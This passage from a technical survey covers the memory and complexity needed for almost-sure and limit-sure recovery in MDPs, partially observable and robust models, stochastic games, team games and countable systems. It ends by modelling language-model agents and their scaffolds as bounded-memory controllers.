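| Reach limit-surely | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

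The practical gain is largest in the last two rows. Those questions are undecidable for hidden states in general, but an algorithm can answer them when an engineer can describe the uncertainty as a list of complete models.

Questions about thresholds below 1 are harder. Chatterjee and colleagues approximate the best worst-case probability of success with an algorithm that uses doubly exponential space. Raskin and Sankur show that exact optimality can also require infinite memory. Their example can be read as an agent monitoring a server that has one of two faults. The agent watches a signal that is more frequent under one fault than under the other, until the server breaks down at a random moment and the agent must choose between two repairs. The best policy picks the repair for the fault that better fits the whole record of observations. That record can have any length, so no bounded-memory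 controller does quite as well, but bounded-memory controllers can come as close as desired.

### Searching for a policy in practice

van der Vegt and colleagues also wrote a program that finds policies for almost-sure recovery. It treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks which of the remaining environments responds. The program explores part of this game and evaluates it twice, once as if the agent won from every unexplored position and once as if it lost from all of them. Where both evaluations agree, the result is final. A policy that works for a set of environments also works for every smaller set, so each success settles many positions that the program never has to visit.

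The table compares two versions of the program with two POMDP methods, one that constructs beliefs explicitly and the SAT-based method of Junges and colleagues. One version of the program first explores positions where few environments remain possible, and the other starts with positions where many remain possible. A dash means the method exceeded 30 minutes or 32 GB of memory.

| Problem | Environments | States | Few first | Many first | Explicit beliefs | SAT solver |
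|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a hidden hole | 39 | 152 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 12.6 s | 121 s |
| Grid with a hidden hole | 199 | 474 | 6.4 s | – | – | – |
| Crossing a road with one car | 80 | 4,000 | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | – | 597 s |
| Catching a moving ghost | 256 | 14,641 | 83 s | 65 s | 16 s | – |
| Mastermind | 81 | 31 | 654 s | 128 s | 250 s | – |
| Ten pairs of faults | 20 | 43 | 131 s | 198 s | 218 s | – |
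| Twelve pairs of faults | 24 | 51 | – | – | – | – |

The program usually does best, but the order of exploration can matter as much as the choice of method. The number of environments is a poor guide to difficulty. All but one of the methods can solve the ghost problem with 256 environments, but none can solve a problem with 24 environments in which the agent has to remember the results of twelve tests.

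The program can also miss a policy that exists, because its game has an opponent who can change the environment at every step. Suppose a server has one of two faults, and each fault has its own fix, which works half the time. Alternating between the fixes eventually recovers the server with probability 1. But in the game, the opponent can respond to each fix as if the server had the other fault, so no fix ever works. This can't happen when the system has no loops. When it has loops, a "yes" from the program is reliable, but a policy may exist even if the program doesn't find one.

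### Opponents that take turns

It is unrealistic to assume that a fault changes sides in this way, but an attacker may. In a turn-based stochastic game, the controller chooses the action in some states, the opponent chooses it in the others, and chance still affects the outcome. A guarantee of recovery must hold against every opponent policy, including one designed with full knowledge of the controller's policy.

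If there are finitely many states and both sides see them, the controller needs no more memory against an opponent than without one. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) recall in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* that the controller always has a deterministic memoryless policy that achieves the highest success probability it can guarantee. Almost-sure and limit-sure recovery therefore coincide, as they do in an MDP.

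### Opponents that move at the same time

This no longer holds when both sides choose their actions simultaneously. Kiefer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player hiding behind a bush wants to get home, and an opponent has one snowball. At each step the player hides or runs, and the opponent waits or throws. If the player runs while the opponent throws, the snowball hits and the player loses. If the player runs while the opponent waits, or hides while the opponent throws, the player gets home. If the player hides while the opponent waits, they repeat the step.

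Suppose the player runs with probability ε at each step and the opponent throws with probability x. The player then gets home with probability

1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

For a given ε, this is lowest when x = 1, where it is 1 − ε. The player can therefore guarantee a probability of success as close to 1 as desired, but no policy guarantees exactly 1. If the player never runs, the opponent waits forever, and if the player might run at some step, the opponent can throw at that step.

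The formula resembles the one for an agent that commits to a standby server with a small probability at each step. The delay is also similar, since the player needs 1/ε steps on average against an opponent who always waits. The agent with the standby server could do better by counting, because chance doesn't react to its plans, but the player can't replace randomness with a counter, because the opponent does react. For example, a player who hides ten times and then runs is certain to lose to an opponent who throws at the eleventh step.

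The controller still needs no memory in these games, as long as it can randomise. For every tolerance above zero, some randomised memoryless policy comes within that tolerance of the best guarantee. If an optimal policy exists, so does an optimal memoryless one. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux first proved this, and Kiefer and colleagues later gave a simpler proof.

### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

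An opponent can also represent uncertainty about probabilities. For example, an engineer may know only that a restart works with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and that the probability may differ between attempts. A robust POMDP gives a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and an adversarial environment picks one of them at every step. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that such models are equivalent to turn-based games with hidden information if each set is a polytope and the environment chooses independently for each state and action.

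To turn a robust POMDP into a game, we let the opponent pick a corner of the set after each of the agent's actions. In the restart example, the corners are 0.3 and 0.5. An opponent who chooses between them with a fair coin produces a probability of 0.4, and a biased coin can produce any other value in the range. Translating games into robust POMDPs is harder because the opponent in the game makes an observation before it replies, while the environment in the robust model has to respond to the agent's action at once. The paper's solution is to insert a dummy step before each of the opponent's moves, in which the agent has only one useful action and the environment makes the observation it would otherwise miss.

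Because the translations preserve sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success, known results about games now apply to robust models as well.

| Question | Both sides see the state | Only the environment sees it | Both see only part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe with probability 1 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach with probability 1 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
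| Return again and again with probability 1 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| Reach and stay with probability 1 | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Reach limit-surely | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |

If only the agent's view is limited, adding uncertainty about the probabilities leaves almost-sure recovery in the same complexity class as for an ordinary POMDP. The problem is open when the environment's view is limited too, even though a less informed environment is a weaker opponent. To exploit that weakness, the agent has to reason about what the environment could know.

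The memory requirement can rise much more sharply than the complexity suggests. A POMDP is a game whose opponent has no choices, so the exponential lower bound on memory also applies to games. For controllers that may not randomise, Chatterjee and Doyen (2012) proved in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that the number of memory states needed for almost-sure recovery can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, even when the controller sees everything and only the opponent's view is limited.

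Robust models are pessimistic if the real probabilities are unknown but fixed. Raskin and Sankur point out that an environment free to choose afresh at every step makes past observations useless for learning. If a restart really has one fixed success rate, an agent can estimate it, and a robust model ignores this possibility. (Samples from a system with fixed but unknown probabilities are the subject of a later section.)

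### Teams that randomise separately

Several agents may have to recover a system together. They can act as a single player if they share a source of random numbers that the opponent can't see. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members each have only a private source.

In one example, two robots have to push an object through a sliding door. At each step both robots choose left or right, while an opponent decides which side is open. If both choose the open side, they succeed. If both choose the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they choose different sides, the object breaks.

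With a shared coin, the robots always agree, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so they succeed eventually with probability 1. If each robot tosses its own coin, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, changes nothing with probability 1/4 and breaks the object with probability 1/2. The overall probability of success is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3,

and no other pair of separate policies guarantees more. The robots could avoid breakage by always choosing left, but an opponent who knows this always opens the right side.

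A little shared randomness makes failure much less likely. If the robots secretly agree on ten random bits beforehand, they can use them for the first ten attempts and toss their own coins after that. They fail with probability (2/3)/2¹⁰, or about 0.0007. Each robot has to store the unused bits, which takes 2,047 memory states.

Brice and colleagues prove that if a team without any shared randomness can guarantee success with probability 1, or with a probability above some threshold, then it can do so with memoryless policies. However, deciding whether such a team can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete, even with two team members and one opponent, while the same question can be decided in polynomial time for a single player.

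The hardness proof uses a game between an opponent and a team of two members who answer separately. The team claims that a network contains k points that are all directly connected to one another. Each member picks a number from 1 to k and names the point with that number, while the opponent picks two numbers to check. If the members' numbers don't match the opponent's, they play again. If they match, the team wins only if the two points are connected when the numbers differ, or identical when the numbers are equal. If the claim is true, the team can win with probability 1. If it is false, the team wins with probability at most 3/4, because its members can't coordinate their answers. Distinguishing these two cases is therefore NP-hard.

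Brice and colleagues again use a SAT solver for the probability-1 question. In a pursuit game where agents must meet at one point while avoiding a pursuer, the solver handled cases with more than 97,000 transitions within ten minutes. For thresholds, encoding the whole game as one system of polynomial inequalities failed even on small cases. A step-by-step approximation with numerical optimisation handled the largest cases, and its result is always a lower bound on what the team can guarantee.

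The result that memory is useless depends on an opponent who can react to what has happened so far. Brice and colleagues show that memory can help the team if the opponent has to use a memoryless policy, which might represent a random process with fixed but unknown probabilities. The team's members can agree to wait, observe how often the process does each thing, and then choose the action that suits those frequencies, much as the card player counts queens and kings before naming one.

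## Systems with unboundedly many states

Every system so far has had a fixed, finite number of states. But much of an agent's environment has no natural size limit, because requests queue up, logs and files grow, and other agents keep sending messages. A countable MDP models such a system using states that form a list s₁, s₂, s₃, … that may never end. The possible lengths of a queue can be listed this way. So can the possible contents of a log file, since any such contents are a finite string of characters.

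Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulate a server that handles 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds sends its request again, up to three times. A surge to 20 requests per second lasts 200 seconds and fills the queue, which still hasn't emptied 600 seconds after the surge ends.

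Retries keep the queue full. With about 90 requests waiting, a new one takes about nine seconds to reach the front, so clients resend. If every attempt times out, each request arrives four times, and the server receives 38 requests per second. An agent that only waits for the surge to pass may wait a very long time, while one that throttles arrivals to 8 per second lets the server recover quickly.

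### When the system drifts away

Without retries, the queue length is a random walk. Each arrival moves it one step away from empty, and each completed request moves it one step closer. The probability p that a step is an arrival is 9.5/19.5 (about 0.487) in normal operation and 20/30 (about 0.667) during the surge.

Let r be the probability that a queue with one request ever becomes empty. The first step either empties the queue or lengthens it to two, and then the queue has to come down by one twice. So

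r = (1 − p) + p · r²,

which has the solutions r = 1 and r = (1 − p)/p. If p is at most 1/2, the queue empties with probability 1. If p is above 1/2, the queue tends to grow, and the smaller solution is the right one. A queue of n requests has to come down n times, so it empties with probability rⁿ.

| Probability p of a step away | Returns from 1 step away | Returns from 10 steps away | Average steps from 1 step away |
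|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.51 | 0.961 | 0.670 | infinite |
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.017 | infinite |

The support is the same in every row, so unlike in a finite MDP, it doesn't determine whether recovery is almost sure. An estimate of p doesn't settle the question either if its margin of error includes 1/2.

*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) uses the walk with p = 0.6 as an example in which every state has a path to safety, but the probability of recovery is below 1 from every state outside the safe region. In a finite system where every state has such a path, the chance of recovering within some fixed number of steps has a positive lower bound that holds in every state. In this walk, the direct path from n steps away has probability 0.4ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

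Real queues do have a limit, and a limit makes the system finite again. If the server rejects new requests once 100 are waiting, the queue empties with probability 1 even when p = 0.6. But starting from a single request, this takes

5 · (1.5¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸

steps on average, or about 64 million years at a thousand steps per second. About two thirds of runs empty the queue early on, and the rest fill it and stay near the limit. Alvaro and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model with retries, where the expected recovery time starts to rise sharply at a queue length of about 75. For a system like this, the infinite model is a better guide than the finite one, because it separates the runs that recover soon from those that, in practice, never do.

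### A ladder with no top

Limit-sure recovery can also differ from almost-sure recovery in these systems, even if the controller sees the full state. Suppose that a repair wipes a server's disk, and that the agent can first copy the data as often as it likes. The state is the number of copies, which the agent can see. Each copy independently turns out to be unreadable with probability 1/2, and the repair succeeds if at least one copy is readable. With i copies, the repair fails with probability 2⁻ⁱ.

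Kiefer and colleagues draw a system of this kind as a ladder. At each rung the controller either climbs to the next or jumps, and jumping from a higher rung is safer. Similarly, an agent can keep making copies to lower the risk of repairing a server. If it makes 20 copies before the repair, it fails about once in a million times, and more copies reduce the risk as far as desired. But some risk remains after any finite number of copies, and the agent never recovers the server if it keeps copying forever.

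This gap cannot arise in a finite MDP, because there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies and one of them is the best. Here there is one for each number of copies, and each extra copy gives a better policy. If the disk has room for only 20 copies, there is a best policy again, but the lowest achievable failure probability is 2⁻²⁰, so recovery isn't even limit-sure.

### Reaching the safe region without memory

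A controller that only has to reach the safe region once can do almost as well as possible without memory, even if the MDP has countably infinitely many states. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that for every countable MDP and every ε above zero, a single deterministic memoryless policy comes within ε of the best possible probability of reaching the region from every starting state. The theorem can fail if the states are uncountable, for example when they are real numbers.

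Ornstein proved the stronger result that the policy achieves at least 1 − ε times the best probability. The difference matters in states where recovery is unlikely. In the walk with p = 0.6, a system 20 steps away recovers with probability 0.0003. A policy with no chance of recovering from there would still be within 0.01 of the best probability, but it would fail the stronger condition.

Kiefer and colleagues explain the proof in two stages. The first stage deals with one starting state. If a policy recovers with a certain probability, then it does so within some number of steps n with nearly the same probability. If every state has finitely many successors, the system can visit only finitely many states in n steps, and a memoryless policy is optimal on that finite part. (A small change to the model covers states with infinitely many successors.)

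The second stage combines the policies for different starting states, which may conflict, into a single table. It goes through the states one by one, fixing more entries as it goes. For the i-th state, it takes a policy that is within εᵢ² of the best there, but copies it into the table only at states where it is within εᵢ of the best. From the i-th state, the system leaves this set of states with probability at most εᵢ, since otherwise the policy would lose more than εᵢ · εᵢ. The new entries therefore work well from the i-th state and lower the best achievable value from any other state by at most εᵢ. If εᵢ halves at each step, the total loss stays below ε.

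Ornstein's theorem also implies that a single memoryless policy recovers with probability 1 from every state where some policy does. The proof restricts the process to those states and to the actions that never leave them. In the restricted process, the theorem gives a memoryless policy that recovers with probability at least 1/2 from each state. By Lévy's zero-one law, the probability of eventual recovery, given the run so far, almost surely tends to 1 if the run recovers and to 0 if it doesn't. Under this policy the probability never falls below 1/2, so it cannot tend to 0, and the system recovers with probability 1.

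*Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) extends this to states whose best probability is below 1. One deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every state that has an optimal policy. The same is true when the goal is to return infinitely often.

### Returning forever

When no optimal policy for repeated return exists, an agent may need infinite memory even for a near-optimal one. Suppose the copies go out of date after each successful repair and the server then fails again, so the agent has to start each cycle with no copies.

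An agent with unlimited memory can make 11 copies before the first repair, 12 before the second and so on. Its total risk over an endless run is at most

2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹³ + ⋯ = 2⁻¹⁰,

or about one in a thousand. A bounded-memory controller that keeps repairing the server eventually loses the data with probability 1, for the same reason as in the standby example. No bounded-memory controller therefore succeeds with positive probability, although success is limit-sure. In practice the difference may not matter. An agent that always makes 20 copies completes about a million repairs on average before it loses the data, which takes nearly 2,900 years at one repair a day.

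The agent can also become cautious too quickly, as an example in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) shows. Suppose that an attempt at caution level i returns the server to health with probability 2⁻ⁱ, destroys it with probability 3⁻ⁱ and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that raises the level after every attempt averages fewer than one recovery over the endless run. If it instead makes 2ⁱ attempts at level i before moving on, it averages about one recovery per level for as long as the server survives, and the server survives forever with probability about 0.11. Starting at level 10 raises the survival probability to about 0.95.

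In both examples the agent could work out what to do from a step counter, which records the number of steps since the start. In 1979, T. P. Hill asked whether the current state and a step counter are always enough to come close to the best probability of repeated return. He had already proved that they are enough when the controller has choices in only finitely many states. Forty years later, Kiefer and colleagues showed that they aren't always enough.

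Their counterexample is a system that passes through an endless series of stages and never visits the same state twice. The n-th stage offers opportunities to reach a safe state with probability 1/n, and each opportunity carries some risk of disaster. In each stage, the controller should take risks until it reaches a safe state, then avoid risk until the next stage. But different routes lead to the same state, so a memoryless policy can't base its action on whether the controller has already reached a safe state in the current stage.

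Let tₙ be the probability that a memoryless policy succeeds once it has the opportunity in stage n, and dₙ the probability that it meets disaster there. The paper proves that dₙ is at least 0.008 · tₙ. To succeed infinitely often with positive probability, the policy needs the sum of tₙ/n to be infinite, and to avoid disaster forever with positive probability, it needs the sum of dₙ/n to be finite. The bound on dₙ makes these conditions incompatible. The final version of the system can visit each state at only one time, so a step counter gives the policy no extra information. One bit of memory, which records whether the controller has succeeded in the current stage, makes success limit-sure.

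A step counter plus one bit is enough in every countable MDP. The controller divides the states into zones further and further from the start, and accepts less risk in each new zone. The bit records whether the system has reached a safe state in the current zone. The system might return to an earlier zone, where the controller would misread the bit, but placing the zone boundaries far enough apart makes this as unlikely as desired.

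### How many choices each state offers

The repeated repairs need infinite memory even though the agent never has more than two choices. For other goals, the number of possible next states matters. In another example from Kiefer and colleagues' snowball game paper, a controller must avoid disaster forever. At every step it picks one of infinitely many actions, and the i-th action causes disaster with probability about 2⁻ⁱ. The controller can make its total risk arbitrarily small by picking a later action each time. A memoryless policy runs the same risk at every step, so it fails with probability 1.

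Suppose the controller instead has to reach the i-th action by climbing a ladder with two choices at each rung. It can then stay safe without memory by climbing forever. Climbing forever doesn't help if the controller has to keep returning to the safe region, which is why finite branching (finitely many successors for each state) removes the need for memory when the goal is to stay safe, but not when the goal is to keep returning.

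*Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) completes the classification. The table shows what a controller needs besides seeing the current state.

| Goal | Near-optimal, finite branching | Near-optimal, infinite branching | Optimal, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the safe region | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Stay in the safe region throughout | nothing | step counter | nothing |
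| Return again and again (Büchi) | step counter and one bit | step counter and one bit | nothing |
| Reach and stay (coBüchi) | nothing | step counter | nothing with finite branching, otherwise a step counter |

The memoryless policy for reaching and staying may have to choose an action that is certain to cause an outage. Suppose that the first attempt to fix a server permanently works with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on, and that each failure causes an outage. The agent can also reset the server, which makes the next attempt count as a first attempt but always causes an outage. An agent that resets after every failure eventually succeeds with probability 1, whereas one that always minimises the risk of another outage never resets and succeeds with probability only about 0.711.

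Kiefer and colleagues give a general rule for systems with finite branching where success with probability 1 is possible from every state. If the chance of avoiding all further outages is at least 1/3, the controller maximises that chance. Otherwise it heads for a state where the chance is at least 2/3. Under this rule, the agent on this server resets after each failure.

### Why a memoryless policy may not fit in a program

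A deterministic memoryless policy is a finite table in a finite MDP, but in a countable MDP the table may have infinitely many rows. There are more such infinite tables than programs, so most of them are uncomputable. If branching is finite, a near-optimal policy for reaching the safe region from one starting state needs only a finite part of the table, because only a finite number of initial steps matter. A policy that recovers almost surely may need rows for states arbitrarily far from the starting state.

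The usual solution is a short rule, such as "copy the data until there are 20 copies, then repair". *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025) studies rules like this for one-counter MDPs, which consist of a finite MDP and a counter that changes by at most one per step. Each policy divides the counter's values into intervals and depends only on the finite MDP's state and the current interval. Either the last interval goes on forever, as in the rule for copies, or the pattern of intervals repeats, as when an agent archives a log at every thousandth entry.

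These policies can't always match the best probability, but they can come as close as desired. A polynomial-space algorithm can check whether a given policy of this kind reaches its target with at least a required probability. Polynomial space is also enough to decide whether one that meets this requirement exists, if the designer has fixed the intervals or limited their number and size.

When there are no limits of this kind and the system has to reach a particular state with the counter at zero, researchers don't know whether any algorithm can solve the problem. This problem is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in number theory, which asks whether a sequence that follows a fixed linear rule, as the Fibonacci numbers do, ever becomes negative.

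The memory a rule needs also depends on whether the system displays the counter. If it does, a fixed program can compare the counter with 20 and needs no memory. If the program has to keep count itself, as the agent with prepaid credit did, the same rule can require infinite memory.

### What learning does far from home

An agent that learns from experience has to act in states it has never visited. Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the instability of local learning algorithms* that this can prevent recovery. They study Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. In its basic form, it stores separate estimates for every state, so what it learns at one queue length does not improve its estimates for the next.

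In the paper's model, an agent manages two queues and chooses between two actions. Always taking one of these actions keeps the expected time to return from any state finite. But in every new state the agent starts with the same initial estimates and tries both actions with positive probability. If this mixture makes the queues grow, the agent keeps reaching new states, where it has only its initial estimates. The paper gives conditions under which the agent has a positive probability of never returning. In one example, either action alone keeps the queues short, but mixing them makes the queues grow.

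Neural networks can generalise from one state to another, but agents that use them often drift away from the desired state too. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found this instability when they trained networks online to minimise the distance to the desired state. To reduce it, they changed the costs to give the agent credit for moving closer to that state, and rescaled the states before feeding them to the network.

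In *RL-QN* (2020), the agent uses a learned policy while the queues are below a threshold and a simple baseline policy above it. The program stays finite, and with a high enough threshold the average backlog comes as close to the optimum as desired. Before training starts, an engineer needs to know at least one baseline policy that can bring long queues back down.

### Opponents with endless options

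Ornstein's theorem holds only partly when there is an opponent. If the opponent has finitely many actions in each state, the controller can still come within ε of its best guarantee without memory, though it may have to randomise when both sides move at once. But the policy may have to depend on the starting state. In *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) construct a turn-based game in which no single memoryless policy is near-optimal from every state, although a policy with one bit of memory can be.

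If the opponent has finitely many actions, the controller can come close to its best guarantee within some fixed number of steps, whatever the opponent does. This can fail if the opponent has infinitely many actions. For example, an attacker who can submit a job of any length can delay the controller beyond any fixed number of steps, even in a game that the controller is certain to win eventually.

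The paper uses infinite choice to build a turn-based game in which the controller never has more than two actions. From every state, the controller has a policy that reaches the target with probability 1 against every opponent. But if the controller uses only a step counter and finite memory, the opponent can hold the controller's probability of success below any positive number, even if the controller randomises and hides its memory from the opponent.

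## How a language-model agent fits the bounded-memory model

Each part of the theory's controller has a counterpart in a language-model agent's software, although the agent doesn't come with a list of memory states. The agent consists of a fixed-weight model and a scaffold, the ordinary program that builds the model's input. The model reads its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes a tool call. The scaffold runs the call and adds the output to the context.

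| Part of the agent | Part of the theory |
|---|---|
| Contents of the context window | memory state m |
| System prompt and the user's first request | initial memory state |
| Fixed weights and the rule for sampling tokens | action-choice function σₐ |
| Appending, truncating and summarising text | memory-update function σᵤ |
| Tool outputs and later messages from the user | observations |
| Tool calls | actions |
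| The server, its files and everything else outside the context | system state s |

Replacing the model or changing how the scaffold shortens the context creates a new controller, and a guarantee for the old one no longer applies. When a model writes the summaries, the memory update is partly random, which Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol's definition allows.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, work out the simplest case, a model that generates text without any tools. Each step appends one token and, once the window is full, deletes the oldest. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the window has

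T + T² + ⋯ + Tᴷ

possible contents, so the model is a finite Markov chain. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 14 states, while GPT-3, from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. The paper proves that the chain's long-run distribution doesn't depend on the prompt. If a scaffold only ever deletes the oldest text, a safety instruction at the start therefore has no lasting effect.

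The result relies on the model giving every token a positive probability at every step. If one of the agent's tools can destroy the server, there is therefore always some chance that the model will call it. Unless the scaffold or the sampling rule blocks that call, the agent can't recover the server with probability 1, however good the model is. An operator who wants the guarantee of the restart-only controller has to remove the rebuild tool. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens can reduce the risk to zero, but someone then has to show that it is zero in every context that can arise.

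### Memory states and bits

The exponential bounds in earlier sections are on the number of memory states. Engineers measure storage in bits, and q bits can represent 2^q states, so these bounds are much smaller when expressed in bits.

| Controller | Memory states | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Restart twice, then rebuild | 3 | 2 |
| Count to 210 in the prime-loop system | 211 | 8 |
| The same with the first ten primes | about 6.5 billion | 33 |
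| Remember the belief support of a system with n states | up to 2ⁿ − 1 | n |
| Reach the safe region and stay there, if any bounded-memory controller can | up to 2⁶ⁿ | 6n |
| Context of 100,000 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^500,000 | 1.66 million |

The capacity in the last row is only about 208 kilobytes, but that is far more than the first three controllers need. Raw capacity rarely limits an agent. The number of states in the real system matters more, as does whether the model keeps the right information about them.

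A controller that stores its belief support explicitly needs one bit for every system state. With 1.66 million bits, it can handle a server with 20 on/off settings, which has about a million configurations, but not one with 21. In practice an agent would use a shorter description, such as "either the disk or the memory is faulty, and everything else is normal". The worst-case systems in earlier sections show that a short enough description doesn't always exist. No context window is large enough for goals that need infinite memory, such as switching to a standby server forever without losing data.

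### Fixed memory, stacks and unlimited stores

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li et al., 2025) classifies agents by the memory their scaffold lets them carry from one step to the next.

| Memory between steps | Example | Matching model | What algorithms can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | a workflow with a fixed set of stages | Markov chain or MDP | whether, and how probably, the agent reaches a given state |
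| A stack of unlimited height | a manager that delegates nested subtasks | probabilistic pushdown system | many questions about reaching a state, but not in general whether two agents can behave in the same ways |
| An unlimited store, readable and writable anywhere | an agent that keeps adding to its notes and rereading them | Turing machine | in general, not even whether the agent reaches a given state |

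An agent with fixed memory forms a Markov chain if its tool outputs have known probabilities. If some outputs are known only to be possible, it forms an MDP, in which an engineer can compute the worst case. The paper recommends the weakest kind of memory that is enough for the task.

An agent with only a context window belongs in the first row. Strictly speaking, so does an agent with a disk, because every disk is finite. But no program can go through 10^500,000 states one by one, so the infinite model may be more useful, as with a long queue, unless the engineer can find a small finite model that behaves like the agent.

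Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the choice with an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500. It can search for flights, check the user's calendar and make a booking. In the fixed-memory design, the agent asks for the destination, date and budget, then confirms the details and books. It stores each answer as one of a fixed set of values. With 200 destinations, 365 dates and 20 price bands, these five stages give

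5 × 200 × 365 × 20 = 7.3 million

states, which fit in 23 bits. A model-checking program can then compute the probability that the agent books a flight without the user's confirmation.

In the second design, the agent keeps a stack of unfinished tasks. If the user asks it to check the calendar before booking a trip, it sets the booking aside, checks the calendar and then resumes the booking. Tasks can be nested to any depth, but the agent always returns to the one it interrupted most recently. Engineers can still analyse this design, although the stack doesn't guarantee that the agent ever finishes. In the third design, the agent keeps notes on everything it finds and can reread them at any time. Engineers can analyse only a limited number of this agent's steps or a finite simplification of the design.

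### When a small model describes the agent

The 7.3 million states describe the booking agent only if they leave out nothing that affects its behaviour. Koohestani and colleagues state this as a condition on an abstraction α, which assigns every detailed configuration c of the agent to one of finitely many states α(c). Let Moves(c, a) be the set of pairs (u, α(d)) such that an agent in configuration c can respond to observation a with action u and end up in configuration d. The abstraction is exact if

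α(c) = α(c′) implies Moves(c, a) = Moves(c′, a) for every observation a.

The condition compares which moves are possible, not how likely they are. In a finite system, this is enough for questions that depend only on the support, such as whether recovery is almost sure, but not for computing probabilities. Suppose two users have reached the confirmation stage with the same destination, date and budget, but one of them mentioned earlier that the trip depends on a visa. A model that can still read the whole conversation might book with probability 0.1 for that user and 0.9 for the other. The abstraction can still be exact, but its confirmation state has no single booking probability. The paper's theorem about Markov chains holds only if the probabilities also match, although it doesn't state this requirement.

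Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the context is itself a memory, so their classification holds only if nothing outside the declared memory can influence the agent. A scaffold can enforce this by building each prompt from only the current stage and the stored answers. The agent would then keep no record of the visa unless the designer had given it a place in the declared memory.

The theorem about possible behaviour also assumes that the model gives a positive probability to every move the scaffold allows. A check for almost-sure recovery therefore treats the model as if it picked at random from those moves. If the agent passes, the guarantee comes from the scaffold's restrictions and does not depend on the model's judgement.

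### Files as memory

A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, is a finite controller with an unlimited tape. An agent that can write files and read them back is similar, even if its context never grows. Koohestani and colleagues point out that several agents with fixed memory also gain the computational power of a Turing machine if they share an unlimited store.

The lower bounds on memory for hidden states assume that the controller can write only to its own memory. Suppose that in the prime-loop system each wait also adds one to a number in a file, and that the agent sees the number. A memoryless policy can now wait until the number reaches 210 and then commit. This moves the count from the memory state m to the system state s, so a checker that searches the pairs (s, m) still has to go through every value of the count.

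Whether an agent needs this kind of help depends on how many histories of observations it must tell apart. Two histories are equivalent if the agent should act the same way after both, whatever it observes next. A deterministic controller can act as it should with bounded memory exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and it then needs one memory state for each class.

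For example, an agent that must permanently shut down a server after two consecutive failed health checks needs three memory states, for "the last check passed", "the last check failed" and "two in a row have failed". An agent that must send a report whenever the total number of failed checks is a perfect square needs infinitely many states, because any two totals eventually require different actions. But if the agent can keep the total in a file and read it digit by digit, a finite controller is enough. The test covers only the agent, so it gives the wrong answer when the environment records what the agent writes and shows it again later.

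Traces in the environment can help an agent even if it doesn't set out to take notes. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that proves that some other observation occurred earlier. They show that a history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing any information about the next observation. In one experiment, agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path.

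This is only indirect evidence about memory states. The experimenters drew the path, so it contained information that the agent hadn't gathered itself, and they measured capacity by the number of weights.

Records outside the context can also outlast the situation that produced them. *Always-On Agents* includes task lists, permissions and credentials among the records that can affect an agent's behavior long after it wrote or received them. A stored credential may still grant access after the user meant it to lapse, and an old summary can override fresh evidence. A model of such an agent has to include these records in the system state, because the agent can treat two servers with identical settings differently if its notes about them differ.

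### Keeping an exact record

Even with plenty of memory, an agent has to update its record correctly at every step. In one experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models received a number at each turn and had to add it to a running total. Models could look up or add numbers reliably over many turns, but their accuracy slowly declined when they also had to carry the total forward. Limited memory can't explain the decline, because the total has only a few digits.

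*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a harder test, in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, had to compute an MD5 hash, a 128-bit value derived from a text by a fixed procedure. The computation takes 196 tool calls, each of which depends on earlier ones. In the basic version, ordinary programs did the arithmetic, and the model only had to copy four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those were correct.

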